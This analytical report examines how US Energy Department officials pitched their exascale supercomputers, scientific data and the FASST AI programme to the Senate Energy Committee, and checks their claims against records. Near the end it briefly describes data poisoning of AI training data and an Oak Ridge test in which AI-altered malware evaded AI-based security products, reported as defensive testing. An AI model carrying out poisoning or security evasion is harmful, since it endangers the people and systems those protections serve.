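# How the US Energy Department presented its supercomputers, data and AI testing to the Senate Energy Committee

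## The committee, the hearings and what the Energy Department asked for

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons and energy policy, and funds much of its physics research. It owns 17 national laboratories, including Argonne in Illinois, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Los Alamos in New Mexico. In September 2023 and September 2024, DOE officials and laboratory scientists told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources (the ENR Committee) that these laboratories were national assets for artificial intelligence (AI). They cited three supercomputers (Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan), large stores of scientific data, some of them classified, and the laboratories' ability to test commercial AI models for national-security risks. On that basis, they asked Congress for a new AI programme.

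The ENR Committee writes laws for DOE and oversees much of its work. Its main tool is authorisation, meaning a law that creates a programme, sets its tasks and often names a yearly sum. The money has to come through appropriations bills, which other committees draft, so an authorised programme can still receive too little funding.

Supercomputers came before an energy committee because DOE's history began with the atomic bomb. In *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*, Turk (2023) traced DOE back to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the bomb, and to the civilian agency that followed it, which did both open and classified research. DOE took over both kinds of research in the 1970s. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is now responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. NNSA needs very large computers to simulate ageing warheads because the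 United States no longer carries out nuclear test explosions.

DOE also uses supercomputers for civilian research. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who chaired the committee at both hearings, reminded colleagues in *Chairman Manchin's Opening Statement* (Manchin, 2023) that DOE is the largest federal supporter of research in the physical sciences. When AI came up, the committee had already authorised the $1.8 billion programme to build exascale computers, which can perform at least 10^18 high-precision operations per second.

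### Two hearings, seven witnesses

The committee called four witnesses in 2023, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Witness List* (2023), and three in 2024.

| Hearing | Witness | Post at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2023 | David Turk | Deputy Secretary of Energy |
| | Rick Stevens | Associate laboratory director, Argonne National Laboratory |
| | Anna Puglisi | Senior fellow, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University |
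| | Andrew Wheeler | Vice president and fellow, Hewlett Packard Enterprise |
| 12 September 2024 | Helena Fu | Director, DOE Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies |
| | Shaun Gleason | Director of science-security initiative integration, Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| | Divyansh Kaushik | Senior fellow, American Policy Ventures |

Charles McMillan, a former director of Los Alamos, was due to testify at a 2024 hearing but died in a car accident the week before. The hearing's official record, the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), also covers quantum computing and cybersecurity, which took up much of the morning.

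The panels were friendly to DOE. Four of the seven witnesses worked for the department or one of its laboratories, and Wheeler's company builds supercomputers for it. The other two, Puglisi and Kaushik, came from outside the department and talked mostly about China. No witness represented another science agency or a company that trains large AI models. The sharpest criticism came from John Barrasso of Wyoming, the senior Republican, and was about espionage. He broadly supported the AI work itself, according to *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research* (Taylor, 2023).

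### The case, and the request

Turk made the argument most clearly, writing that the Manhattan Project had begun with nothing but that on AI "we are not starting from zero". Congress had spent billions of dollars on computing over the previous decade, so DOE already had the hardware, software and talent, including a laboratory workforce of over 70,000. Turk argued that companies could not fill the same role alone because they cannot see the classified information that describes many of the threats, they invest where their customers are, and they face state-backed rivals.

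Past spending justifies more spending only if things bought for one purpose suit another. In this case, machines designed largely for simulation would have to be good at training AI, and data from physics experiments would have to be useful for training models. The witnesses mostly took this for granted, but in 2024 Gleason conceded to the senators that data has little value for AI until someone has organised it and, in some cases, labelled it. The data that Congress had supposedly paid for therefore still needed a good deal of work, and producing "AI-ready data", as the result is usually called, was to be a large part of the new programme.

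In 2023, Turk presented the Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) programme to the committee as a "specific proposal for your consideration", according to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*. The programme grew out of seven meetings that the laboratories had held over four years with more than 1,300 researchers, and out of a report that six of the laboratories published in 2023. Stevens, a lead author of that report, also spoke to the committee about the plan.

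A year later, Fu described the parts of FASST: AI-ready data, a new generation of computers, models that "deeply understand science, math, physics, and chemistry", and the use of those models on problems in research, energy and national security. After Senator Angus King of Maine read out a ChatGPT poem that wrongly gave the committee a senator from Texas, Fu used the example to explain how FASST's models would differ from commercial chatbots. Commercial models learn from text that people have put on the internet, she said, whereas FASST would train on scientific data of known origin. She thought this difference was decisive for uses such as running the electricity grid, where a mistake can cause a blackout.

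Stevens asked for more than anyone else. In *Testimony of Rick Stevens*, Stevens (2023) wrote that building an advanced AI capability for science, energy and security before other countries did would take a project of "similar scale and investment as the Manhattan Project". His proposal would combine DOE's science office, NNSA and the applied energy programmes in one effort, with a network of research clusters run jointly with universities and companies. It included work to make AI hardware 100 times as energy-efficient within ten years. In person, Stevens went further and spoke of "an artificial general intelligence for science", or perhaps a superintelligence. He said DOE was the only agency that had all the necessary resources.

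Stevens named no price. The closest the written testimony came was to say that leading AI groups each had about 1,000 researchers and developers working on a small number of models, and needed millions of dollars of computing time. Stevens also addressed the objection that DOE could simply buy GPT-4. He said researchers should use commercial systems as much as possible where those were the best tool and openness was not a problem. But he argued that DOE also needed its own models, for three reasons: companies would never train deeply on its specialised data, its uses demanded known training data and checkable output, and some of the work had to stay inside secure facilities. The need for secure facilities seems to me the hardest of these to dispute, but it does not show that DOE has to train the models it runs there.

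Turk's case and Stevens's are somewhat at odds. The next step should be fairly cheap if most of the equipment is already in place, but if the job is another Manhattan Project, the existing equipment covers only the first part of the cost.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

The first funding figures appeared in July 2024. On 10 July, Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced a bill to write FASST into law. Six days later, DOE separately published details of the initiative, promising the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems. Dabbs (2024), in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*, pointed out that the initiative depended on funding from Congress.

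The Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) exists in two versions. The version first introduced would have given the Secretary of Energy 180 days to set up FASST as one centralised programme for training data, computing, building models and adapting them to particular problems. National laboratories would have competed to host at least eight AI research centres. DOE would have hired and trained at least 500 new researchers and run a programme to evaluate AI risks. Other sections covered faster federal permits, the queue of power plants waiting to join the grid, and the electricity demand of data centres. The bill would also have made Fu's office permanent in law.

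The bill authorised $2.4 billion a year for FASST over five years, or $12 billion in total. Manchin had put all federal spending on AI at about $3.3 billion a year in 2023, so FASST's annual funding would have equalled nearly three-quarters of that. It would also have exceeded the whole $1.8 billion exascale programme. Each of the eight centres was to get at least $30 million a year, or $240 million in all, a tenth of the annual amount. Another tenth was for education and training, and the bill did not specify how to divide the rest.

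The bill defined "foundation model" oddly. The term normally means a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, but the bill's definition covered only those that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The bill also directed DOE to develop "best-in-class" foundation models for open science. Read literally, it directed DOE to build dangerous models for open research, which the sponsors can hardly have meant.

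In *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024), a press release from Senator Lisa Murkowski's office, Manchin argued that the bill would safeguard taxpayers' money by using existing laboratories "instead of starting from scratch." At the September hearing he entered a letter of support from AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron. All five are computer or chip companies, and the bill directed DOE to buy more computers.

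The ENR Committee approved the bill on 19 November 2024, according to the American Institute of Physics tracking page *Department of Energy AI Act*. The text it sent to the full Senate two days later kept FASST's eight centres and 500 researchers but dropped the $2.4 billion a year, the $30 million minimum for each centre and the education share. That U.S. Senate text authorises spending only in a new section on screening laboratory visitors from countries such as China and Russia, and gives no amount.

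The House Science Committee approved a separate Department of Energy AI bill in September, according to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024), and members hoped to move AI legislation in the weeks after the election. The Senate bill got no further before that Congress ended in January 2025, and AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as "now defunct".

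### Would it have avoided duplication?

Manchin argued in 2023, on grounds of thrift, that Congress should strengthen existing programmes "rather than creating duplicative new programs at other agencies". In 2024 he identified the agency he had in mind as the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research and training at universities across the country. He asked Fu whether the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law on semiconductors and research, had sent NSF money to "recreate what you are already doing".

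In the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's record, Fu said that NSF trains people and gives grants, while DOE takes on problems that need very large teams and facilities. She said their work overlaps in the National AI Research Resource, an NSF-led effort to give researchers access to computing. DOE had kept Summit, an older supercomputer at Oak Ridge, running for longer so that the resource's pilot could use it. Manchin pressed her on whether DOE could do more if it received the money, and Fu repeated that the roles were "very, very complementary". Gleason and Kaushik agreed. Gleason said NSF provides access "for the masses", while the laboratories provide leading equipment and experts to help people use it. Kaushik placed basic research with NSF, and large, ambitious projects and national security with DOE. Manchin replied that it sounded as if they were "doing better than we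 are at working together".

None of the three witnesses told the chairman that NSF was copying DOE, though each had the chance. Their answer is believable but poorly supported, because nobody gave a figure and NSF was not represented. Kaushik's dividing line is also hard to reconcile with the case for DOE, which rests partly on the department being the biggest federal funder of physical science, much of it basic. Some overlap clearly exists, since Wheeler had told the committee in 2023 that NSF's centres use the same supercomputing technology that his company develops for DOE. The best evidence of cooperation is Summit, an existing machine that went to users whom NSF wanted to serve.

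I read the exchange as supporting a narrower claim than Manchin's. The laboratories can do things that NSF grants cannot, above all classified work, but that does not mean money for NSF's AI computing is wasted. The bill did little to settle the matter, because its one explicit instruction to "minimize duplication" applied to DOE's own eight centres.

### Manchin's China chart

The argument for acting quickly was competition with China. In 2023 Manchin compared expected Chinese AI investment of over $26 billion a year by 2026 with the US government's $3.3 billion. Turk and Stevens gave a similar figure for China, though Stevens warned that hard numbers were difficult to obtain and estimated that Chinese public investment at the time was between $2 billion and $9 billion a year.

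A year later Manchin no longer cited spending figures because, he said, the US government did not trust what China reported. Instead, he displayed a chart behind his chair. It showed China ahead of the United States in artificial intelligence, by 37% to 13%, and in advanced data analytics, by 31% to 15%. The United States led in quantum computing, by 34% to 15%, and narrowly in high-performance computing. Manchin said China had "37 percent more capabilities and authenticity" in AI.

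The contents list of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's record describes the chart as a ranking of countries by their percentage of quality research papers, and Manchin mentioned a few moments later that the data came from published papers. The 37% is China's share of those papers, nearly three times the American share. That is a serious finding about research, but it doesn't measure what either country's AI systems can do.

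Later in the hearing John Hoeven of North Dakota asked which metrics show who is ahead, and Kaushik's answer amounted to a correction. Kaushik said that papers are a guide to basic research and that no single metric gives the full picture. American developers were "undisputedly in the lead" in the capabilities of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time, although the Chinese company DeepSeek was already publishing competitive results. That lead belonged to private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If anything, the chart supports more spending on basic research, which Kaushik had just said was NSF's role.

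### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

The White House later took up, in another form, what Congress had not enacted. In November 2025 President Trump issued an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led programme for AI in science. An executive order can direct agencies but cannot appropriate money. On 10 December the department announced over $320 million in awards, drawing on existing DOE appropriations and on the 2025 tax and spending law, which the administration calls the Working Families Tax Cut. According to *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), the awards were to begin an "integrated American Science and Security Platform", with the aim of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering.

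The mission's headline figures are much larger. About 15 agencies have committed over $5 billion, and industry has committed $2.5 billion. But commitments are less firm than appropriations, and both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 contained about $467.8 million, roughly a fifth of what Manchin and Murkowski had wanted to authorise for each year of FASST.

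Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. In November, AIP's news service was still carrying a headline that spending decisions "await a lame-duck Congress". This suggests that the final amounts were not yet settled, though a headline is weak evidence.

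## Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan as machines for AI

DOE owns the three computers its witnesses talked about most. Oak Ridge's Frontier became the first machine to pass the exascale mark on the public ranking in 2022, and Argonne's Aurora followed in 2024. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California was still installing El Capitan at the time of the second hearing. All three combine conventional processors with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Companies also train AI models on GPUs, so the witnesses could present these simulation machines as AI infrastructure.

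The speed and power figures below come from TOP500 (2026), a project that has ranked the world's supercomputers twice a year since 1993. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and one exaflop is 10^18 FLOP per second.

| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Argonne, Illinois | Lawrence Livermore, California |
| Main purpose | Open science | Open science | Nuclear stockpile |
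| GPUs | AMD MI250X | Intel Data Center GPU Max | AMD MI300A (combined with conventional processors) |
| Linpack speed | 1.353 exaflops | 1.012 exaflops | 1.809 exaflops |
| Power | 24.6 megawatts | 38.7 megawatts | 29.7 megawatts |

Frontier's computing centre is an Office of Science user facility, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer debuts as world's fastest, breaking exascale barrier* (2022). Researchers from universities, companies and other agencies can apply for time there, and Aurora works the same way. El Capitan, the most powerful of the three, belongs to NNSA. Wheeler told the committee in *Statement of Andrew Wheeler* (2023) that it was for research on the nuclear deterrent, so outside scientists can't count on using it. Gleason blurred this difference in 2024 when he listed all three among "the first open science exascale computers".

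### What a Linpack rank measures

Linpack, the benchmark behind the ranking, measures how fast a computer solves one very large system of equations. It uses 64 bits for every number, which gives about 16 significant digits. Simulations often need that accuracy because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Training a neural network usually doesn't, so developers do most of the arithmetic with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Modern GPUs have special circuits that handle these smaller numbers many times faster, but Linpack leaves those circuits mostly unused.

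A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, solves a similar problem mostly in low precision and then corrects the answer to full accuracy. On this benchmark, TOP500 (2026) ranked El Capitan first at 16.7 exaflops, Aurora second at 11.6 and Frontier third at 11.4, even though Aurora is a quarter slower than Frontier on Linpack. China's LineShine, which leads the Linpack ranking, came fourth at 7.92. It has no GPUs, so low precision speeds it up only 3.6 times, compared with 8 to 12 times for the DOE machines.

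HPL-MxP is a better guide to AI, but it still measures equation-solving. Training also depends on how much memory the processors have, how quickly they can exchange results, and whether the whole machine can keep running for weeks, while a benchmark run takes only hours. In a long training run, one failed processor can halt thousands of others until the operators restart the job from a saved copy. A high score therefore doesn't show that a machine is ready for a three-month job. When Aurora took first place on HPL-MxP in 2024 with 10.6 exaflops, it was still suffering hardware and cooling failures and an unstable network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel-powered Aurora supercomputer fails to dethrone AMD-powered Frontier on Top500 list*.

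### The testimony against the records

Turk told the senators in September 2023 that the second exascale machine, Aurora, would provide "twice this capacity" that year, meaning twice Frontier's. TOP500 reported that Aurora entered its list in November 2023 at 0.585 exaflops, about half of Frontier's 1.194, because Argonne had run the Linpack test on only half of the planned system. By the following May it had reached 1.012 exaflops with 87% of its nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine), according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne’s Aurora supercomputer breaks exascale barrier* (2024), and it has stayed at that speed since. "Twice" comes close only if one compares Aurora's theoretical peak, 1.98 exaflops, with Frontier's measured Linpack speed, which may be where the figure came from. insideHPC's *At ISC 2024* (2024) blamed much of Aurora's lateness on Intel's late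 delivery of its GPUs.

Turk said Frontier had more capacity than the next four systems combined. This was still true on the June 2023 TOP500 list, which was current when he testified and on which the next four systems add up to 1.138 exaflops (TOP500, 2023).

TOP500's *Highlights* (2024) lists Aurora second on Linpack, behind Frontier at 1.206 exaflops. Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois, Argonne's home state, wrongly said in 2024 that Aurora held "the top spot among the most powerful supercomputers in the world". Argonne had claimed the top spot only on HPL-MxP, and Durbin seems to have confused the two results. Manchin and Barrasso, speaking just before him, correctly said that DOE had the two fastest machines on the TOP500 list.

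*Testimony of Helena Fu* (2024) states that DOE's exascale project had helped deliver the first official exascale systems "that used less than 20 megawatts of power". As a total, this is false, because Frontier drew 21.1 megawatts during its first record run, according to TOP500 (2022). Its full load is 29 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD-Powered Frontier Supercomputer Breaks the Exascale Barrier, Now Fastest in the World*. But Frontier delivered 1.102 exaflops in the record run, or one exaflop for every 19.1 megawatts, and Fu was probably giving this ratio as if it were a total.

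Even the ratio holds for only Frontier, one of the two machines then running. Aurora, the other, needs about 38 megawatts per exaflop, twice Fu's figure. El Capitan, which came later, needs only about 16. Fu also cited a 400% improvement in energy use over earlier DOE systems. Frontier did about 3.5 times as much work per watt as Summit, its predecessor at Oak Ridge, and roughly four times as much as Livermore's Sierra, so her claim was roughly right if she meant "four times as good".

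### "Openly benchmarked"

Turk said DOE had four of the ten fastest "openly-benchmarked" supercomputers. The qualifier is needed because a machine appears on the TOP500 list only if its owner runs the Linpack test and submits the result. By May 2024 China was known to have several exascale systems that had never gone through the test, insideHPC reported. China had stopped taking part altogether, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025). In 2024 Fu, Manchin and Barrasso all dropped the qualifier and spoke of the world's two fastest supercomputers. The list supported this claim, but nobody in the room could show that it held for machines that had not been submitted.

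LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, ended DOE's run at the top of the TOP500 list in June 2026. It entered the list for the first time at 2.198 exaflops, more than 20% ahead of El Capitan. The top ten did not change in the 16 November edition, so El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora still rank second, third and fourth (TOP500, 2026). The United States has 163 systems on the list and China has 18, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The list almost certainly undercounts China's supercomputers, because China has kept many machines off it before.

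American technology companies are largely missing from the ranking too. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only machine from a large AI developer in the top ten. The November list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (Shilov, 2026) linked this to AI data centres buying up the new hardware. A machine ranked third on this list may therefore rank much lower among all machines used for AI.

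### The trillion-parameter model

Gleason (2024) wrote in *Testimony of Dr. Shaun Gleason* that the exascale machines "can be used to train and test the largest AI foundation models". As an example, he said in person that Oak Ridge had worked with AMD and Microsoft on software that could train a model with one trillion parameters on Frontier. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.

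In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023), Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, nearly all of them at Oak Ridge, describe how to train such models. The first problem was memory. A trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 terabytes during training, because the computer has to store the parameters, the corrections it is about to make, and a running record of earlier corrections. Each MI250X card has two GPUs with 64 gigabytes each, so a single copy of the model takes up well over 200 GPUs.

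The group therefore split the work in three ways at once. They divided the arithmetic within each layer of the model among neighbouring GPUs, which must exchange results after every layer. This is only practical inside one node, where the connections are fastest. They also gave different layers to different groups of GPUs, so data moves through the model as on an assembly line. GPUs at either end of the line wait while it fills and empties. With p stages and m small batches of data, the simplest version wastes about (p − 1)/m of the GPUs' time, or 9% for 16 stages and 160 batches. Finally, they ran several copies of the model on different data and combined what each copy had learned.

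Software was also a problem. The standard training code, from Nvidia and Microsoft, was written for Nvidia chips, but Frontier uses AMD chips. Dash and colleagues had to convert parts of the code and switch off others. A laboratory that buys AMD or Intel GPUs has to do this kind of work, which a company with Nvidia clusters mostly avoids.

The GPUs reached 31.96% of their theoretical peak speed with the trillion-parameter model, 36.14% with a 175-billion-parameter model and 38.38% with a 22-billion-parameter model. The largest test used 3,072 half-cards (1,536 full cards), about 4% of Frontier. Up to that size, increasing the GPUs and data together did not reduce efficiency. These are good engineering results, but the researchers stopped once they had measured the speed and never set out to train a model to completion.

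### How long would Frontier need?

When Hoeven asked about metrics in 2024, Fu mentioned the figure of 10^26 in President Biden's executive order on AI, which refers to the total FLOP used to train a model. Hoeven replied, "It's just an input," and Fu agreed that the measure was imperfect, according to the record of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. The figure is still a convenient way to test Gleason's claim.

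Frontier was built with 9,408 nodes of four cards each, or 37,632 cards, which fits Wheeler's "nearly 40,000 GPUs". Each half-card has a 16-bit peak of 191.5 trillion FLOP per second, so a full card has 383 trillion. If the whole machine ran at the 32% that Dash and colleagues measured:

- 37,632 × 383 trillion = 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP per second at peak
- 32% of that = 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- 10^26 ÷ (4.6 × 10^18) = 2.2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 250 days

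This estimate is optimistic. The 32% comes from a twenty-fifth of the machine, and efficiency usually falls as more processors must be synchronized. The calculation also ignores breakdowns and assumes that nobody else uses Frontier for eight months. Dash and colleagues estimate that training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. On the same assumptions, that is about 300 days of computing. On the 1,536 cards they used, 10^26 FLOP would take nearly 17 years.

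Companies had overtaken Frontier by the time Gleason testified. Elon Musk's xAI started up a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs in Memphis around the time of the hearing. That cluster would finish in about 37 days, given the H100's listed 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second and the same 32%. Companies have since built bigger clusters with faster chips. Companies rarely publish benchmark results, so electricity use is the easiest way to compare the machines. Kaushik told the senators that Oracle had begun work on a data centre of one gigawatt. Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan together draw 93 megawatts, less than a tenth of that.

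Smaller models are more feasible on Frontier. One that needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP would occupy the whole machine for about 75 days, which is a long time but not an unreasonable one. A weaker version of Gleason's claim is therefore still defensible. Frontier can hold a very large model and could probably train a useful one, but a leading company could do it several times faster and try again if the first attempt failed.

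### Did DOE help to invent the AI chip?

DOE's witnesses also claimed some credit for the companies' hardware. Fu wrote that the Exascale Computing Project, the department's programme to prepare the technology and software for these machines, had helped develop "critical components of the computer chips that power today's leading AI models". Turk had made much the same claim in 2023, and neither witness named a component or a chip.

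Wheeler, who gave the committee the most detail, said a programme called PathForward had granted $258 million to American technology companies, including his employer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), and the supercomputer maker Cray, which HPE later bought. The money let them design a new kind of supercomputer that ran faster on much less power. The resulting product, the HPE Cray EX, became the basis for all three exascale machines.

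This is good evidence that public money improved supercomputers. It is weaker evidence about AI chips, and it comes from a supplier who was asking Congress for "continued investment". The technology did find other buyers, including Eni, the Italian oil company, which owns two machines on the current list with the same AMD GPUs as Frontier and El Capitan. But Eni's machines don't show that the technology contributed to leading AI models, and the testimony doesn't link any DOE contract to the processors that trained one. DOE's claim is plausible, since chip designers reuse their work, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

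Wheeler also argued that ordinary servers and the traditional public cloud were "neither an efficient nor sufficient solution" for large AI models. Microsoft's seventh-place machine, Eagle, runs in its Azure cloud.

### 70,000 people, or 40,000

DOE's witnesses called the workforce their most valuable asset but gave different figures for its size. Turk said the laboratories had over 70,000 scientists, engineers, researchers and support staff. A year later Fu used almost the same words but put the number at over 40,000, while Gleason wrote of approximately 70,000 employees at the same hearing. Most likely, the larger number covers everybody and the smaller one only technical staff. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, spoke of "40,000 scientists and engineers" to a House committee in 2025, which fits that explanation. But Fu's 40,000 explicitly included support personnel, so one of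 the descriptions must be wrong.

The dispute hardly matters for AI, because neither figure is a count of people who can train a large model. Stevens had estimated that a leading AI group has about 1,000 people. No witness said how many of DOE's tens of thousands of people did comparable work.

When Hoeven asked whether laboratory staff were leaving for other countries, Fu said they were leaving for other companies, which paid "quite a lot more". Gleason, who had hired for several research groups, couldn't think of anyone he had lost abroad but said "we lose a lot to industry". He would rather lose them to American companies than to foreign ones, and he thought those who stayed did so for the mission and the freedom to do science without a profit motive. Oak Ridge was sending scientists into middle and high schools to encourage future recruits, but this will not ease the shortage this decade.

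Fu hoped mainly that the equipment would attract people. They come to the laboratories, she said, "because of that supercomputer, or because of that neutron source". This is convincing for neutron scattering, since no technology company is likely to build a rival facility, but it was already doubtful for AI in 2024. A researcher who wants the largest cluster can find it at a company and earn more there.

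### The next machines

DOE has since turned to computers designed for AI from the start, which companies are helping it build. Gil (2025), in *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*, described five of them to the House Science Committee in December 2025. Doudna, at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California, is meant to speed up AI training for science. Mission and Vision will combine simulation with AI for NNSA. Oak Ridge is developing Discovery with AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and Argonne is developing Solstice with Nvidia and Oracle.

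Gil said that such partnerships would bring systems online "in record time", a notable promise after Aurora's delays. He gave no speeds or prices, and he didn't say how the partners would divide the computing time. For Solstice, that division could matter most, because Oracle sells computing to customers that include AI companies, while Frontier's users compete for time with other scientists.

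## Scientific data and classified computing

Stevens argued against relying on commercial models, citing specialised data, reliability and security, but his remarks at the hearing weakened the argument about data. He told the senators that models trained on millions of scientific papers had become useful in research perhaps a decade earlier than expected, and that DOE had no department-wide strategy for using them, according to Rev's *Senate Committee Holds Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Competitiveness Transcript* (2023). Commercial models have improved enormously since then, and by August 2025 the laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). In July 2026 Meta said its own models, including the image-analysis systems Segment Anything and DINO, powered the first projects of the Genesis Mission. Both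 announcements promote a partnership, and a count of applications doesn't show how much the science improved. But scientists have clearly found many uses for models that weren't trained on DOE's data.

### How much data DOE has

The committee heard several versions of the claim that DOE has the most data, but nobody said how much data it has. Turk called the department the largest producer of unclassified and classified scientific data, and also the largest generator and user of scientific and technical data in the country. Manchin said that DOE manages more scientific data than any other federal agency. His claim is the easiest to believe because it doesn't compare DOE with companies or universities.

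Turk cited DOE's network of 34 user facilities, which include X-ray sources, neutron sources and supercomputers, as evidence. These facilities produce a great deal of data, but they mostly serve outside researchers doing open science. They therefore provide little evidence about the classified part of the claim, which no outsider can check.

Stevens wrote that DOE had "thousands of times more scientific data" than the largest AI models were trained on. He gave no source, but the claim is probably right if the data is measured in bytes. He later mentioned pooling "exabytes" of observations, experimental results and simulation output. An exabyte is a million terabytes. A language model's training set of 10 trillion tokens, at about four bytes of text per token, is about 40 terabytes, so a single exabyte is 25,000 times as much.

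Thompson (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of US Science Datasets*, gives a more exact ratio: the Genesis Mission has several exabytes of data available, or 14,000 times GPT-5's training data. This is weak evidence because it comes from a private newsletter and both halves of the ratio are estimates. Thompson also gives the total as about a quintillion tokens, or one token for every few bytes, which suggests that the bytes were converted to tokens at roughly the rate for text.

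That rate makes little sense for instrument readings. An X-ray detector with a million pixels that stores two bytes per pixel and takes 1,000 pictures a second would record 173 terabytes in a day, more than four times the language model's 40-terabyte training set. If the sample hardly changes, most of the pictures will be nearly identical, and researchers may use the whole day's recording to answer one question about one material. The training text covers a huge range of subjects, and the people who wrote it have already selected and explained what matters. Simulations can inflate the total even more, because a program of a few megabytes can write petabytes of output that all follow from its equations and starting conditions. That output may take a lot of computing to reproduce and be well worth keeping, but its size doesn't show how much a model could learn from it.

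Stevens had a better argument available, that companies lack this kind of data. Turk gave the example of a team from Argonne, universities and hardware companies that had won a prize for a model that learned from virus genomes instead of human language. The team used it to study how the virus behind COVID-19 evolved. A year before he testified in person, Kaushik submitted a written statement to the committee, *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy’s Role* (2023). In it, he wanted FASST to build models for seismic and electromagnetic signals because existing ones were lacking. Even a chatbot trained on every seismology paper would not have learned from the recordings themselves. This supports building a set of specialised models, some fairly small, more than it supports building a government rival to GPT-4.

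### From a detector to a trained model

Gleason listed Oak Ridge's Spallation Neutron Source among the instruments that could supply training data for discovering new materials. It fires neutrons at a sample, and detectors record where and when the scattered neutrons arrive, but this raw data is almost useless to a model.

Scientists first subtract the background signal, correct for differences between detectors and turn the arrivals into a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Then they add the sample's composition, its temperature and the instrument's settings, which may be in a separate file or somebody's notebook. To include measurements from another laboratory, they have to convert everything to the same units and format. If a model is meant to infer a material's structure from its pattern, each training example must also be labeled with the correct structure. The team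 can train the model only after these steps, and it holds back some examples to test the model on patterns it has not seen.

Simulation data needs no detector corrections, and labeling it takes little work because the researchers chose the inputs. Stevens wrote that early AI methods had sped up some calculations in weather prediction and molecular structure by a factor of 100 or more. But a model trained on simulations also learns their approximations, so researchers still have to check it against real measurements.

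Gleason told the senators that many people underestimate this work, which he called unexciting but "really the most important." The Genesis Mission now has a team for it. According to the Department of Energy's *data team fact sheet*, the team is to convert raw data through automated and human-guided steps and record where each dataset came from.

Fu's example of what DOE had already achieved was much simpler. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and the reports usually end up in binders on a shelf. As part of a pilot project on faster permits, DOE had digitised the whole collection, which Fu thought came to "millions and millions of pages", and opened it to scientists and companies. The work is useful and fits Turk's remark a year earlier that the government had a "treasure trove"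 of old permit applications. But the reports were written in English, so a language model can read them once they have been scanned properly, and DOE intended companies to build tools with them. The example supports paying for data preparation, but it doesn't show that DOE needs to train the models.

In some places the data doesn't exist. Murkowski said that six to eight inches of rain fell on the day of a deadly landslide in Ketchikan, her hometown, but a weather station perhaps half a mile away recorded less than two. Fu answered that FASST would bring together climate, energy and public data from many sources, which would help researchers find existing measurements but could not supply measurements that were never taken.

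Gil, who also directs the Genesis Mission, said in November 2026 that "a huge amount of effort" was still required to make existing datasets AI-ready, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). AIP reported that Gil had said at a separate hearing on the mission that the work would have to go "discipline by discipline and field by field". This is sensible, since a fusion experiment and a genome need different corrections and labels, but it means that success in one field will not automatically carry over to the next. The amount of work left in 2026 also means that the "comprehensive, well-curated datasets" of Turk's 2023 opening statement were partly an aspiration.

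### Known data and checked answers

Stevens's second reason was reliability, and it does help to know what a model was trained on. Gleason warned that an adversary can fill websites with disinformation and wait for AI developers to collect it, a technique called data poisoning. Commercial models have become far more capable since 2023, but their developers still don't usually publish their full training data, so a laboratory that finds an error often can't trace it to a source. DOE could trace errors in a model it had trained on its own records.

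Good data doesn't guarantee good answers, however. A model trained on flawless records of a power grid may still fail in a storm unlike any in the records. DOE would therefore have to test its own models too, and it can test commercial products without having built them. Gleason said Oak Ridge had used AI in an experiment to alter existing malicious software. The altered versions got past the latest commercial AI-based security products about 80% of the time, and the laboratory gave the vendors the results so they could improve their products. Stevens's demand for reliability is reasonable, but it mostly supports independent testing.

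### Why weapons data needs separate computers

A secure enclave is a closed computing environment for sensitive work. When the work is classified, the machines sit in guarded rooms on a network cut off from the public internet. Users need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see the particular information, and staff control and record what goes in or out.

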